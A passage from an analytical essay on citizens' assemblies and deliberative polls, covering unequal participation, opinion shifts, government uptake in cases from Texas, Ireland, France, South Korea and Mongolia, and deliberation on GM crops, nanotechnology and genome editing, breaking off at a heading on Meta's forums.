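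Unlike groups in a deliberative poll, the groups in this experiment had no moderator, had to reach a decision, and had only white members. A moderator, or the speaking queue on Stanford's platform, may narrow gaps in participation. In a 2009 dissertation on online deliberative polls, Alice Siu found that advantaged and disadvantaged participants spoke for about the same length of time. Real juries, which have no outside moderator, are more like the groups in the experiment. *Representation through Participation*, an analysis of 2,189 jurors on 302 criminal juries, found that social status still affects how much people take part, although the patterns for race and gender differed from those in earlier research.

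### Whose opinions the group moves towards

Unequal speaking time would matter less if it had no effect on what people ended up thinking. Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions*, looked for such effects in 21 deliberative polls, with 372 small groups and 5,736 participants. Each group discussed several issues, which gave 2,601 pairs of a group and an issue. With opinions on a scale from 0 to 1, they calculated three quantities for each pair:

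- Homogenisation: how much the spread of opinions in the group shrank, measured by the standard deviation.
- Polarisation: how far the group's average moved towards whichever end of the scale was nearer at the start.
- Domination: how far the group's average moved towards the initial average of its advantaged members, such as men or the better educated.

Suppose a group's average support for free tuition is 0.60 and the average among its men is 0.70. If the group's average rises to 0.65, polarisation and domination by men are both 0.05. If it falls to 0.55, both are −0.05.

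Luskin and colleagues reasoned that all three quantities should usually be well above zero if people mostly seek approval and defer to confident speakers. If people mostly weigh the merits, they have no particular reason to shift their opinions in these directions, so each effect should occur in about half of cases.

Opinions became more alike in 59.5% of cases, but the average reduction in spread was only 0.013. Groups polarised in 45.4% of cases and on average moved 0.022 away from the nearer extreme. They moved towards their advantaged members in 45 to 49% of cases, depending on whether advantage was defined by gender, education, income or all three together. The advantaged and disadvantaged moved towards each other, and the advantaged moved slightly further in the separate comparisons by gender, education and income.

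These averages are small because some groups moved towards an extreme and others away from it, so the movements largely cancelled out across the sample. A typical group's average opinion on an issue still moved by about 0.09, almost a tenth of the scale. The cancelling out is reassuring for a deliberative poll with 20 or 30 groups, but less so for a citizens' jury, which meets as one group and has no others to offset an unlucky result.

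The test for domination is also weaker than it sounds. If men and women start with nearly the same average opinion, whether a later shift counts as moving towards the men is almost a matter of chance. A few confident men could persuade everyone, including other men, to adopt a new position, and the measure might record this as the opposite of domination. Luskin and colleagues claim to measure only where the group as a whole ended up, not who influenced whom. Women could have had little chance to speak, which is a valid complaint even if the final average did not move towards the men's. The results are therefore compatible with those of Karpowitz and colleagues, who studied speaking time and perceived influence.

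Luskin and colleagues, who include Fishkin, attribute the results to design features of deliberative polls, such as random assignment to groups and the absence of shows of hands and group decisions. The 21 polls provide no direct evidence on whether citizens' assemblies, whose members must make group decisions, avoid the same distortions.

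## What governments have done with the results

A government, parliament or regulator usually decides what to do with a mini-public's results, so even an excellent discussion can change nothing. What these bodies do with the results, known as uptake, is harder to study than a change of opinion. Researchers can give half of a sample a weekend of discussion and leave the other half at home, but they can't rerun Ireland's abortion referendum without the assembly that preceded it. A case study can establish that officials acted after a mini-public, and sometimes that they changed their plans, but not what they would have done otherwise. Researchers are also more likely to write up cases in which officials acted.

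### Wind power in Texas

Between 1996 and 1998, eight electric utilities in and around Texas held deliberative polls because state rules required them to consult the public when planning how to meet future demand. *Listening to Customers* (Lehr, Guild and colleagues, 2003) describes the results and what followed. Each utility asked customers how much more they would pay per month for different options. The table gives the range of median answers across the utilities.

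| Option | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable energy | $1 to $5 | $1.50 to $6.50 |
| Energy efficiency | $0 (except in El Paso) | $1 to $3 |
| Fossil fuels or bought-in power | $0 | $0 (with one exception) |

In 1999, the Texas legislature required companies to add 2,000 megawatts of renewable capacity by 2009. They had built more than 1,000 by 2003 and were on course to reach the full target in 2005.

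Even before deliberating, more than half of customers wanted their utility to pursue renewable energy first, and in many of the polls that share fell, sometimes sharply, as people switched to efficiency. An ordinary telephone survey would have shown the utilities that renewables were popular. Lehr and colleagues think the polls influenced officials mainly because the officials attended and heard customers discuss costs and trade-offs intelligently. Pat Wood, who chaired the state's utility commission, watched the first small groups through a window, according to the Texas Tribune's *How Public Got Behind TX Wind Power* (2013). Wood later told a newspaper "I was not Mr. Tree Hugger", but said he had learned from travelling the state and studying in-depth surveys that there was a sizeable market for renewable energy.

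Lehr and colleagues, who worked on the polls, write that it would be "disingenuous" to give the polls sole credit. Texas has excellent wind, and bids for new wind farms were already competitive with fossil fuel plants. Hurlbut (2008), in *A Look Behind the Texas Renewable Portfolio Standard*, adds that the target was part of a much larger bill to open the electricity market to competition, which the state's leaders wanted and consumer groups opposed. Including renewables won over environmental groups. Hurlbut, a former economist at the commission, reports that political leaders gave the polls great weight, but doubts that the target would have passed on its own.

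One utility also had some evidence that its customers' opinions lasted. When opponents challenged its plan to add 25 to 50 cents to monthly bills for a wind farm, it surveyed the participants again, more than a year after the event. They found the charge acceptable and suggested the company might do more. In America in One Room, by contrast, most changes had faded within ten months, though the utility's survey concerned only a single small charge.

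### Ireland's abortion referendum

In 1983, two-thirds of Irish voters approved the eighth amendment to the constitution, which protected the right to life of the unborn. Only another referendum could remove it. In 2016, parliament set up a Citizens' Assembly of 99 randomly selected people and made abortion its first topic. Over five weekends, the members heard from 25 experts, 17 advocacy groups and six women whom the amendment had affected. The assembly's chair gave the results to a committee of the Oireachtas (2017), Ireland's parliament:

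| Recommendation | Members in favour |
|---|---|
| Do not keep the constitutional provision in full | 87% |
| Replace or amend it | 56% |
| Explicitly authorise parliament to legislate on abortion | 57% |
| Allow abortion after rape | 89% |
| Allow abortion for socio-economic reasons | 72% |
| Allow abortion without restriction as to reasons | 64% |

Members of Ireland's Citizens' Assembly could attach time limits to each ground for abortion. The chair acknowledged that the results had surprised some people and stressed that they were only recommendations. An all-party committee then reached a similarly liberal position, and in May 2018 66.4% of voters chose to repeal the Eighth Amendment.

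The assembly probably did not create this majority. In *The Death of Conservative Ireland*, Elkink, Farrell and colleagues (2019) analysed an exit poll of 3,779 voters and found that 87% of those under 25 had voted yes, compared with 30% of those over 75. Weekly attendance at mass had fallen from 90% in 1973 to 30% among the voters in the poll. The assembly did not create the pressure for a referendum either, since at least one independent politician had made one a condition of joining the government in 2016.

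The assembly may have had more influence on politicians. Elkink and colleagues note that politicians had been slow to act, partly because earlier abortion campaigns were so bitter. The assembly gave them evidence that a varied group of citizens could study the issue for months and support a liberal law. It may therefore have affected when the referendum was held, or how far the government's proposals went, more than which side won.

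### France's climate convention

The 150 members of France's Citizens' Convention for Climate met seven times between October 2019 and June 2020 to work out how the country could cut carbon emissions by 40% by 2030. They delivered 149 proposals. President Emmanuel Macron rejected three and promised to treat the other 146 *sans filtre* (without a filter).

People understood Macron's "sans filtre" (unfiltered) promise to the French Citizens' Convention for Climate in three ways. A deputy quoted in the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de la convention citoyenne pour le climat* described it as an offer to open an unfiltered discussion. Natura Sciences, a French environmental news site, reported it as a commitment to pass the proposals on. A later parliamentary question, the Assemblée nationale's *Reprise « sans filtre » des propositions de la CCC*, treated it as a promise to adopt them. Macron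 could keep the first two versions even if no proposal became law. He could not keep the third alone because policy depends on many institutions, as LSE's *Can citizen deliberation address the climate crisis* (2022) points out. Courant (2021), in *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate*, calls the episode a cautionary tale of the state making a promise it could not keep.

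The government's climate bill weakened some of the proposals it included. The members wanted to make ecocide, or severe damage to the environment, a crime, but the government made it a lesser offence. They also wanted environmental labels on products, but according to a comparison by the Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat (2021), the bill made introducing them conditional on an economic and social evaluation of trials. When the members met again to score the government's response, they gave its treatment of ecocide an average of 2.7 out of 10. A source at the environment ministry told the press that this was no surprise, since the government had been open about disagreeing.

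A later study, *Policy impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025), is less gloomy. It found that the convention took up some proposals that had not been part of the established political debate, and that the government responded better to detailed proposals. The detail may not have caused the better response, however, so other assemblies might not benefit from writing in more detail. The convention's members may have found it easiest to be precise about policies that officials and experts had already worked out.

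### South Korea's reactor poll

The South Korean government went against its own policy after a deliberative poll. Moon Jae-in became president in 2017 promising to end the country's use of nuclear power, and halted construction of two reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. They were 28.8% complete and had already cost $1.4 billion. After protests, Moon agreed to let a deliberative poll settle the matter. (Researchers have since tried to simulate this poll with AI.)

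According to Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation, the organisers surveyed 20,000 people and, from the 5,981 who were interested in taking part, chose 500 by lot within groups defined by gender, age and opinion on the reactors. For a month, participants studied a 70-page briefing and watched online lectures from both sides. The case against the reactors came first in half of the briefings and second in the other half. In October, 471 people attended a three-day forum, and 59.5% of them then voted to resume construction.

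Moon accepted the result within days. World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision* reports that he thanked the organising committee for "making the difficult choices on behalf of the people" and asked opponents of the reactors to respect the outcome. This is better evidence of influence than the Texan or Irish cases, because the participants chose the opposite of what Moon had said he wanted. But the halt was already unpopular, and he may have welcomed a dignified way to reverse it.

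Participants also answered a question about nuclear power in general. Power Magazine reports that 53.2% wanted to reduce it, 35.5% to keep it at its current level and 9.7% to increase it. Moon cited this result when he ruled out building any more reactors. With 471 participants, the margin of error is about 4.5 points, so the poll clearly showed majority support for finishing the two reactors. It also showed that reduction was the most popular of the three long-term options, but 53.2% was too close to half to establish that most of the public supported it. President Yoon Suk Yeol, who took office in 2022, abandoned the phase-out.

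Critics complained that stopping construction before the poll had put pressure on participants to vote against the reactors, but most participants still supported building them. The participants had a better complaint, that there was too little time for discussion. Each hour-long small-group session gave nine or ten people about six minutes each, minus the time they spent agreeing on questions for the experts.

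A 2020 consultation on the Wolseong nuclear plant was more contentious. It recorded 81.4% support, but anti-nuclear groups called it hasty and invalid because it had excluded people from the nearby city of Ulsan, according to Asia Business Daily's *Review Committee "81.4% Support in Resident Vote"*. Random selection and balanced briefings can't resolve a dispute over who was excluded, because someone has to decide who is eligible before the lottery begins.

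### Mongolia's legal requirement

Mongolia's parliament has to hold a deliberative poll before it can consider certain constitutional amendments. It passed this law in February 2017, and the first national poll took place that April, with 669 participants. The ruling party held 65 of the 76 seats in parliament at the time, enough to change the constitution without any other party's votes.

Odonkhuu (2017), in *Mongolia’s (flawed) experiment with deliberative polling in constitutional reform*, accuses the party of controlling the poll. Its parliamentary majority chose the six themes and appointed every member of the council that ran the poll. Participants received the briefing booklet only on the day of the event. Five of its pages covered a proposed State Control Organisation, described as "the best model", while each of the other 13 issues got only one or two. One question asked both whether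 the existing system for holding officials accountable worked well and what people thought of creating a new accountability body. Because many Mongolians think officials are corrupt, the answer was easy to predict.

Officials could also read too much into vague answers. Participants agreed that the constitution should clarify the principles for appointing judges. The working group that drafted the amendments then used this agreement to justify moving the power to appoint Supreme Court judges from the president to parliament, a change the participants had not been asked about.

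ConstitutionNet's *Deliberative Polling for Constitutional Change in Mongolia* gives a more favourable account, in which working groups from several parties prepared the agenda after wide consultation and respected civic leaders had the final say over the process. The participants also exercised their own judgment, rejecting a second chamber of parliament and an indirectly elected president. Still, the council's formal authority was a weak safeguard if the ruling party could choose its members.

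Mongolia's parliament amended the constitution in November 2019, after a first Deliberative Poll, according to CDDRL's *Deliberative Polling "Fosters Peace and Instigates Positive Change Among People of Mongolia"*. Before a second poll in 2023, the organisers gathered about 600 suggestions from experts and 500 from the public and civil society, which gave outsiders more influence over the agenda. *Deliberative Polling® Leads to New Constitutional Amendment in Mongolia*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports 82% support for a larger parliament and 71% for electing some of its members by proportional representation. Parliament then enlarged itself from 76 to 126 members, with 48 elected proportionally.

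These percentages leave out participants who did not take a side. If a fifth of participants were neutral, 82% of those who took a side would be 66% of the whole group. The poll's influence on parliament is also hard to judge, since politicians often have their own reasons to want more seats.

### Uptake rates and selective adoption

The OECD has compared recommendations with what authorities did across multiple cases. In about two out of three, the authority accepted at least half of the recommendations, according to *What are the hard conversations happening around the world*, a summary of the OECD's research.

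Governments can accept a recommendation without carrying it out, so this figure may overstate what they did. A rate also gives each recommendation equal weight. Suppose an assembly makes ten recommendations, and the government adopts eight that it was already planning and rejects the two that would have changed its policy. Its uptake rate is 80%, but the assembly has had no influence. A government that adopted only the two difficult recommendations would have a rate of 20%, although its assembly would have achieved more. The rate also depends on who does the counting, since France's treatment of ecocide could be recorded as acceptance, partial acceptance or rejection.

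Politicians can also use a mini-public to support what they already wanted, and ignore it when it disagrees. The European Union has tried several remedies for this in its Citizens' Panels, which bring together about 150 randomly chosen people from all member states. One is to link a panel to a specific decision. FRFG's *Reflections from the European Citizens’ Panel on Intergenerational Fairness* praises the European Commission for telling a 2025 panel from the start that its proposals, which eventually numbered 24, would feed into a planned strategy, whereas earlier panels had much broader remits.

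Another remedy is to report back to panel members. An earlier panel had advised on the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034. When the Commission completed its budget proposal, it left open whether it had adopted the specific actions the panel suggested, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission completes long term EU budget with Citizens’ Panel recommendations*. The European Commission's *Citizens help shape the EU’s long-term budget* describes an event the Commission held in February 2026 to tell members what had happened to their work. Such an event is useful to the members, but it doesn't oblige anyone to adopt a proposal or publish reasons for rejecting it.

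The latest panel, on democratic resilience, finished on 22 November 2026. It made 23 recommendations after three sessions over three months, according to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience*. The members discussed topics including political transparency, social media, AI and media literacy. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* (2026) reports that the recommendations include boosting participation through lifelong learning and critical thinking. The Commission can easily welcome a goal this broad, but it will be hard to check whether the goal has been met. It is too early to know what the Commission will do with any of the recommendations.

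### Standing assemblies

If a government can choose whether to hold a mini-public, it can avoid asking questions whose answers it might not like. Some places have tried to prevent this by making mini-publics permanent.

The best-known permanent mini-public is in East Belgium, Belgium's small German-speaking region, whose parliament created a Citizens' Council in 2019. The council has 24 members, drawn by lot from people who have already served in a citizens' assembly. It chooses topics for separate assemblies of up to 50 people to discuss. The regional parliament must debate the assemblies' recommendations with the citizens. It can reject them, but it has to give reasons.

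Paris created a standing assembly of 100 residents in 2021. The assembly can draft proposals for the city council and choose topics for citizens' juries. In 2024, the council adopted a set of measures on homelessness that citizens had written.

The OECD counted 41 such institutionalised arrangements in 2023, up from 22 in 2020, mostly in local and regional government. Many more mini-publics are one-off events. The OECD's *Citizen participation and deliberation* counts 716 mini-publics of all kinds in 28 member countries up to 2023, while the *2025 review* counts over 400 in Germany alone. The two counts use different criteria, so they can't be compared directly.

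Some assemblies listed as permanent are not guaranteed to continue. Mehr Demokratie's *Permanent citizens' assemblies worldwide* includes both Aachen, which set up a permanent council in 2023 and selects a new group every year, and Arnsberg, which held assemblies four years in a row but had not committed to any after 2025.

### Whether other people accept the results

Even if a government adopts everything a mini-public recommends, people who did not take part may reject the result. Two Canadian provinces held referendums on electoral systems that citizens' assemblies had designed, and both proposals failed. In British Columbia, 57.7% of voters supported the proposal in 2005, but the government had set a threshold of 60%. In Ontario, only about 37% supported the proposal in 2007.

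Elkink and colleagues tested whether knowing about the Irish assembly affected how people voted on abortion. They asked three factual questions about it, and each correct answer was associated with about 40% higher odds of voting yes, after adjusting for age, religion, party and opinions on abortion. For someone who otherwise had a 50% chance of voting yes, this would raise the chance to about 59%. Trust in the assembly made no detectable difference.

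This doesn't show that learning about the assembly persuaded anybody. One question asked whether only supporters of repeal had been represented in the assembly. An opponent of abortion who suspected the organisers had rigged it would get this question wrong and also vote no, so the measure of knowledge partly reflects suspicion. The researchers also couldn't adjust for general political knowledge, because a different group of voters had answered the questions about it.

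In an experiment reported in *Can the use of minipublics backfire?* (2023), van Dijk and Lefevere gave Belgian survey respondents different accounts of how a decision was made. Compared with a decision by elected politicians alone, a mini-public increased political support if the government adopted all its recommendations and reduced it if the government ignored them. Respondents were reacting to short descriptions rather than real events, but the result suggests that a government that intends to ignore a mini-public's recommendations would do better not to convene one.

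### Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review

In Oregon, mini-publics give their advice to voters rather than to the government. Citizens can put proposed laws to a statewide vote, and voters often decide on several complicated measures at once. Since 2010, panels of about 20 to 24 randomly chosen voters have studied some of these measures for several days, questioning supporters, opponents and experts. Each panel then writes a one-page statement of the most important facts and the best arguments on each side, and the state prints this in the pamphlet it sends to voters.

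This addresses the problem Downs described, because reading one page takes far less effort than studying a measure. Voters can also see the panel's reasons and disagree with them.

One of the first panels considered a measure to lengthen minimum sentences for some repeat offenders. Of the panel's 24 members, 21 opposed it. John Gastil and colleagues ran an experiment in which some voters read the panel's statement before the election, and these voters were much less likely to support the measure. The measure still passed with about 57% of the vote. Many people had never heard of the panel, so a statement that persuades its readers may still have little effect on the result.

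### Lafont and Landemore

Cristina Lafont thinks mini-publics should inform public debate, not make decisions for everyone else. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she argues that giving them decision-making power would require other citizens to defer blindly. Those citizens would have to obey decisions made by strangers they did not choose and cannot remove, without having gone through the reasoning themselves.

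Supporters reply that the members of a mini-public resemble the population, so they will decide as everyone else would after the same discussion. Lafont answers that no individual can infer from this what she herself would have decided. Take a Pennsylvania voter who favours free tuition and learns that support fell from 59% to 47% among the participants. If she had attended, she might have changed her mind or been among the 47% still in favour, and she can't work out which from the participants' resemblance to the state's voters as a whole. She can at least choose a politician who shares her values, and vote against that politician at the next election.

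The objection becomes stronger the more deliberation changes participants' minds. If they keep their original views, their recommendation matches public opinion but adds little to an ordinary poll. Once their views have changed a great deal, the recommendation no longer matches what the public thinks, and imposing it means overruling the majority. Lafont would rather have the participants try to persuade that majority.

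The philosopher Hélène Landemore defends giving real power to citizens chosen by lot. In *Open Democracy* (2020), she argues that elections already require people to defer to others, and that elected politicians are much less like the population than a group chosen by lot. Candidates need money, confidence and connections, so most people have little chance of holding office. A lottery gives everyone an equal chance, and regular rotation prevents a permanent political class from forming.

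Landemore also thinks deference need not be blind. A majority could authorise the system in advance, for example in a referendum. The assembly could publish its evidence and reasons and accept outside proposals, and citizens could have the right to force a popular vote on its decisions. The Pennsylvania voter would still be bound by decisions she disagreed with, as she is now, but she could see why the assembly had made them and campaign to overturn them.

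Lafont and Landemore disagree about what makes a decision democratic. Lafont holds that citizens must be able to endorse the laws on reflection, which requires persuading the wider public. Landemore thinks it can be enough for citizens to have an equal chance to govern and a real power to overrule those who do. She is right that voters rarely follow the reasoning behind the laws their parliaments pass, but her case depends heavily on her safeguards, and few real mini-publics have all of them.

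Lafont's objection therefore applies more to some of these cases than others. Irish voters didn't have to defer to anyone, because they made the final decision in a referendum. South Koreans had no such vote on the reactors, and Moon described the choice as one made on the people's behalf. But the decision was still legally the president's, and voters could hold the government responsible for it at the next election. A binding assembly would remove that option unless citizens had some other way to overrule it.

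## Deliberation on biotechnology, nanotechnology and genome editing

Most people may not yet have an opinion on a new technology, so Lafont's worry that mini-publics will overrule majority opinion may not apply. *National Citizens' Technology Forum* (Hamlett, Cobb and Guston, 2008) describes a group of Americans who spent a month discussing whether to use nanotechnology to enhance human abilities. The share with no opinion on whether the benefits would exceed the risks fell from 55% beforehand to 3% afterwards.

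Experts often disagree about new technologies too, because nobody has yet seen their long-term effects. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described the dilemma this creates for governments. Early on, they can change a technology's course cheaply but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and consumers depend on it, and change has become slow and expensive.

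Suppose a company develops a genetically modified (GM) crop. If the government bans it before anyone plants it, the company loses the money it spent on research. A ban twenty years later, when the crop fills half the country's fields, would disrupt the food supply. But it may take twenty years to find out whether the crop harms wildlife.

### The case for deliberating early

Mini-publics can't remove this dilemma, because their members can't foresee a technology's effects any better than the experts they question. But they can help decide which risks are worth taking, who should benefit and which uses to forbid. *Global citizen deliberation on genome editing* (Dryzek, Nicol and colleagues, 2020) argues that scientific knowledge gives nobody special authority on such questions, and that people who already hold firm views often seem to have a stake in the answer. Early deliberation can also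 bring out objections that would otherwise emerge only after the technology was in use, when a public outcry is costly and disruptive.

But people depend more on the organisers when they arrive with fewer opinions. Participants discussing free tuition can check the briefing against their own experience of paying for college. Hardly anyone can do this with a brain implant that doesn't exist. If someone arrives with no opinion and leaves opposed, researchers can't tell from her survey answers whether she worked out what she thinks or picked up the briefing's emphasis.

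Dryzek and colleagues acknowledge the related criticism that public engagement can quietly build support for existing policies by leaving their assumptions unchallenged. They reply that governments have so little policy on genome editing that no framing clearly dominates yet. This is only a partial answer, because whoever writes the question and briefing has to choose a framing even if the government has none.

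### Consensus conferences in Denmark and Britain

The consensus conference, a Danish format from 1987, leaves more of the framing to the participants, who nominate the experts and write the questions. The Danish Board of Technology then takes their report to parliament. Danish panels on food irradiation and genetic modification advised against government funding of these technologies, and parliament endorsed the advice, according to the Open University's *Consensus conference on plant biotechnology*.

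Britain held its first consensus conference in 1994, on plant biotechnology. The Science Museum ran it with the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council, a public funder of such research. About 400 people answered newspaper advertisements, and the organisers picked 16. The Independent reported that they chose at random, but the Open University's *Consensus conferences* describes a steering committee selecting a cross-section of the population, including an A-level student, a retired engineer, a road sweeper and an airline pilot.

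The panel first gathered in Oxford, as Durant (1994), in *Science Consensus Conference*, explained at the time. Times Higher Education described the rest of the procedure:

1. Over two weekends, the members learned about the subject and settled on seven questions, such as what moral problems plant biotechnology raises and whether regulation could be effective.
2. In November, they questioned experts for three days in London, in front of the public and the press. The experts included people from Zeneca Seeds, Greenpeace and a government advisory committee.
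3. They then wrote an eight-page summary of their conclusions without outside help.

The research council's chief executive promised to take the findings into account in funding discussions, but the Open University judges their effect on policy negligible. It also calls the report rather bland, a common result when everyone has to agree. The need for consensus can't fully explain this, because the Danish panels also had to agree and still advised against funding two whole technologies. A better explanation may be that the British organisers mainly wanted to try out the method, and no politician had committed to acting on the result.

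In 1994, GM crops had attracted little public attention in Britain. The government was free to change course but under little pressure to do so.

### Who was counted in GM Nation

By 2003, the position had reversed. Imports of North American soya that mixed GM and conventional beans had helped alarm the public, and a moratorium was delaying commercial GM crops. The government launched a national debate called GM Nation?, which the Open University's *The GM Nation? debate* describes as rushed and too late.

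The debate began with six regional events, which led to several hundred local meetings. Anyone could attend these or fill in a questionnaire. The organisers also recruited ten discussion groups, excluding people who already knew a lot about the controversy or were involved in it. These groups met twice, two weeks apart. Independent evaluators commissioned a national survey immediately after the debate.

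| Source | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open questionnaires | 36,557, self-selected | 54% never wanted GM crops grown in the UK, and 2% accepted them in any circumstances |
| Recruited groups | 77 | Mostly uncertain; preferred delay and more tests to a permanent ban |
| National survey | 1,363, matched to the population by quotas | 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and about 40% did neither |

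In the questionnaires, 54% of respondents never wanted GM crops grown, according to *Most Britons oppose GM crops*, an account by the campaign group GMWatch. In the survey, 36% opposed GM food, according to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004). A minister who saw only the questionnaires would have concluded that most of the public wanted a permanent ban. Never wanting a GM crop grown is a stronger position than opposing GM food, so the real gap between the two groups was probably wider than these figures suggest.

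Self-selection is the obvious explanation. *UK public strongly rejects GM foods* (Coghlan, 2003) reports that observers at the meetings counted five opponents for every person who was neutral or in favour. Groups opposed to GM food, including the National Federation of Women's Institutes, had urged their members to attend.

The recruited groups were also an imperfect sample of the public. Their 77 members were too few for reliable percentages, and excluding everyone deeply involved in the issue left out some members of the public, many of them opponents. The organisers had presented the groups as a check on whether the open meetings were representative, but played this down after two critics challenged it in *Nature*.

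Still, these groups provide some evidence on whether briefings create opinions, because their members spent the two weeks finding their own information. They became more worried about the risks, above all long-term effects on health, and more convinced of some benefits, such as new medicines, and no single briefing could have caused these changes. But much of what they read came second-hand from interested parties, so it wasn't as balanced as an organiser's briefing should be.

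Many participants suspected that the government had already made up its mind. Michael Meacher, an environment minister until 2003, later told the Open University that the debate was "cheese-paring" because the government didn't want too many people to take part.

### The National Citizens' Technology Forum

American organisers tried to involve the public earlier. In March 2008, a research centre at Arizona State University held the National Citizens' Technology Forum at six sites, in New Hampshire, Georgia, Wisconsin, Colorado, Arizona and California. Participants read a 61-page briefing and met for a weekend at their own site. They then joined nine two-hour online sessions with experts and people from the other sites, and met for a final weekend to write a report that everyone at their site could accept.

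The organisers recruited through advertisements and paid each participant $500. Cobb (2011), in *Creating informed public opinion*, counts 85 people at the first meeting and at most 73 who answered both questionnaires. There was no control group. Only 9% of participants were Republicans, compared with 27% of Americans, and a third had been to graduate school.

The new opinions went both ways. The share who thought the benefits would exceed the risks rose from 23% to 46%, and the share who thought the opposite rose from 6% to 28%. Among people with an opinion, the optimists' share barely changed, from 51% to 47%, while the pessimists' share doubled, from 13% to 29%. Participants also became more critical of most of the specific applications they considered:

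| Application | Opposed before | Opposed after | In favour before | In favour after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implants that detect disease early | 1% | 3% | 89% | 89% |
| Bionic eyes that magnify | 14% | 36% | 32% | 29% |
| Sending information to the brain during sleep | 27% | 40% | 37% | 26% |
| Sending information from one brain to another | 30% | 51% | 31% | 11% |
| Drugs that stop prisoners escaping | 41% | 51% | 34% | 26% |

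The briefing may have influenced these answers. It included fictional scenes from the future, including one about a chip that feeds information to the brain overnight. Users gradually lose the ability to sleep unless they wear a "disruptor cage" on their heads, and they need nine months of classes to learn to think with the chip. Scientists had checked that the scenes were technically plausible, but a writer could have described an equally plausible chip without the cage. The organisers could have tested how much such details matter by giving different sites different scenes, but all six sites used the same document.

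Participants' average score on six factual questions rose from 4.0 to 5.3, but their scores didn't explain their opinions or how these changed. Cobb thinks the questions may have covered the wrong facts. He also looked for group polarisation and found that, on risks and benefits, only one of the six groups moved further in the direction it already leaned. He warns that this may not hold for more contentious topics, since people who care little about an issue have little reason to press others to conform.

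All six groups worried about whether regulation would be effective and asked for more public information. Five wanted fair access to enhancements, research on treating disease to come first, careful safety monitoring, and both public and private investment. The groups' views were not independent, because they had read the same briefing and talked to each other online.

Organisers briefed a congressional caucus on the reports a year later. *The U.S. National Citizens' Technology Forum on Human Enhancement* points out that the forum had no formal link to policymakers' decisions, although recruiters had said it would produce recommendations for them. By the end of the forum, participants felt more competent to take part in politics but slightly less confident that officials would listen.

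### Juries and a planned assembly on genome editing

Genome editing lets scientists change DNA at chosen points. If they edit an embryo, the person who develops from it can pass the change on to their descendants. Twenty-one people with personal experience of genetic disease met for four days near Cambridge in September 2022. The organisers asked them whether there were "any circumstances" in which the government should consider legalising the editing of human embryos for "serious genetic conditions". British law banned the use of an edited embryo to start a pregnancy.

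According to Wellcome Connecting Science's *Report of the UK Citizens Jury on Human Embryo Editing* (2022), the organisers drew the jurors from 95 eligible volunteers, using a random number generator and targets for characteristics such as gender and ethnicity. They wanted the panel to resemble patients of genetic clinics, not the whole public, so they aimed to give three-quarters of the places to women, who attend these clinics more often than men.

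At the end of the second day, after hearing the evidence, 16 jurors voted yes, 2 voted no and 3 didn't know. Some complained that the question was leading, since the word "any" made it hard to say no. The facilitators then switched to a scale from 0 to 10:

| Position | Day 3 | Day 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 or 10 (at 10, the government should be debating a change now) | 5 | 13 |
| 7 or 8 (at 8, it should consider a change, but only with strong guarantees) | 11 | 4 |
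| 6 (uncertain, leaning towards yes) | 3 | 2 |
| 4 or 5 (undecided, or leaning towards no) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 or 3 (at 2, perhaps in future, but not now) | 2 | 2 |
| 0 or 1 (at 0, never) | 0 | 0 |

Wellcome Connecting Science reports the final result as 17 to 4. The four must include the two jurors at 6, who leaned towards yes, so the result could equally be 19 to 2. The last two jurors chose a statement that there may be acceptable circumstances in the future, which is arguably also a yes to a question about "any circumstances", so the complaint about the wording was justified. Nobody voted before hearing the evidence, so the votes can't show how much the jury as a whole changed people's minds.

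The jurors' 15 recommendations are more informative than their vote. They wanted embryo editing allowed only where no alternative exists, under a clear framework for deciding which conditions qualify. They asked for equal access through the National Health Service, protection from discrimination by insurers, and support for parents who refuse editing. They opposed any use of it for enhancement.

Jurors disagreed most over what counts as a "serious" condition. Some who lived with a disease heard the word as a judgement on the value of their lives, while parents whose children had died saw the issue differently. Opponents feared that genome editing would worsen the treatment of disabled people and noted that the jury had too few members who had been disabled from birth.

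The organisers said they would share the report with policymakers. Involve, which ran the discussions, describes the jury as part of a larger project, the global citizens' assembly that Dryzek and colleagues proposed in 2020. Under their proposal, at least 100 people from around the world would meet for a week or more, possibly starting with whether there should be global principles for regulating genome editing. They wanted the assembly to be global because researchers can move work that is forbidden in one country to another with weaker rules. The assembly would have no legal power, but its report could influence bodies such as the World Health Organization.

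Participedia lists the project as ongoing, with juries in Britain and Australia as its components. Organisers have shown that a global assembly on another subject is feasible. In March 2026, 105 people from around the world finished deliberating on food and climate change and agreed on 22 calls to action, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Climate and food from a global perspective* (2026).

### Approval with conditions

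Few of these groups rejected a technology outright or accepted it without conditions. The recruited GM groups wanted more trials, firm regulation and proven benefits to society before farmers planted GM crops. The American groups wanted investment and close monitoring, and the embryo-editing jurors attached 15 conditions to their approval. Distrust of business was also common. Only 13% of the American participants had much confidence that companies would protect the public from the risks of nanotechnology.

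The format encourages conditional answers. When a group has to write something that both enthusiasts and doubters can sign, adding a condition is often the easiest solution. The embryo-editing jurors drafted their recommendations on a form that began "There needs to be…". But people give similar answers without deliberation. Ipsos' *GM Food* reports that in the British survey of 2003, 85% said too little was known about the long-term health effects of GM food, yet 45% thought GM crops could benefit consumers and 56% thought they could benefit developing countries. In the same survey, 79% wanted regulators separate from government. Deliberation seems mainly to have added detail to conditions that people already wanted.

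The recruited GM groups and the American participants became more worried as they learned more, while the embryo-editing jurors became keener on editing between the third and fourth days. The jurors knew the diseases at first hand, and many had considered genetic testing of their own embryos. The organisers had also told them to assume that editing would one day be completely accurate, so they could concentrate on the ethics. This removed much of the worry about unknown health effects, the GM groups' main concern, and a jury told to expect occasional errors might have voted differently.

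## Deliberation on artificial intelligence

Companies that sell AI have sponsored several of the largest deliberations on it, whereas public bodies, universities and charities ran those on GM crops, nanotechnology and genome editing. The companies can act on the results directly, since they can change a chatbot without waiting for a law. But they have a say in the questions, and participants can't vote them out if they ignore the answers.

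### Meta's forums

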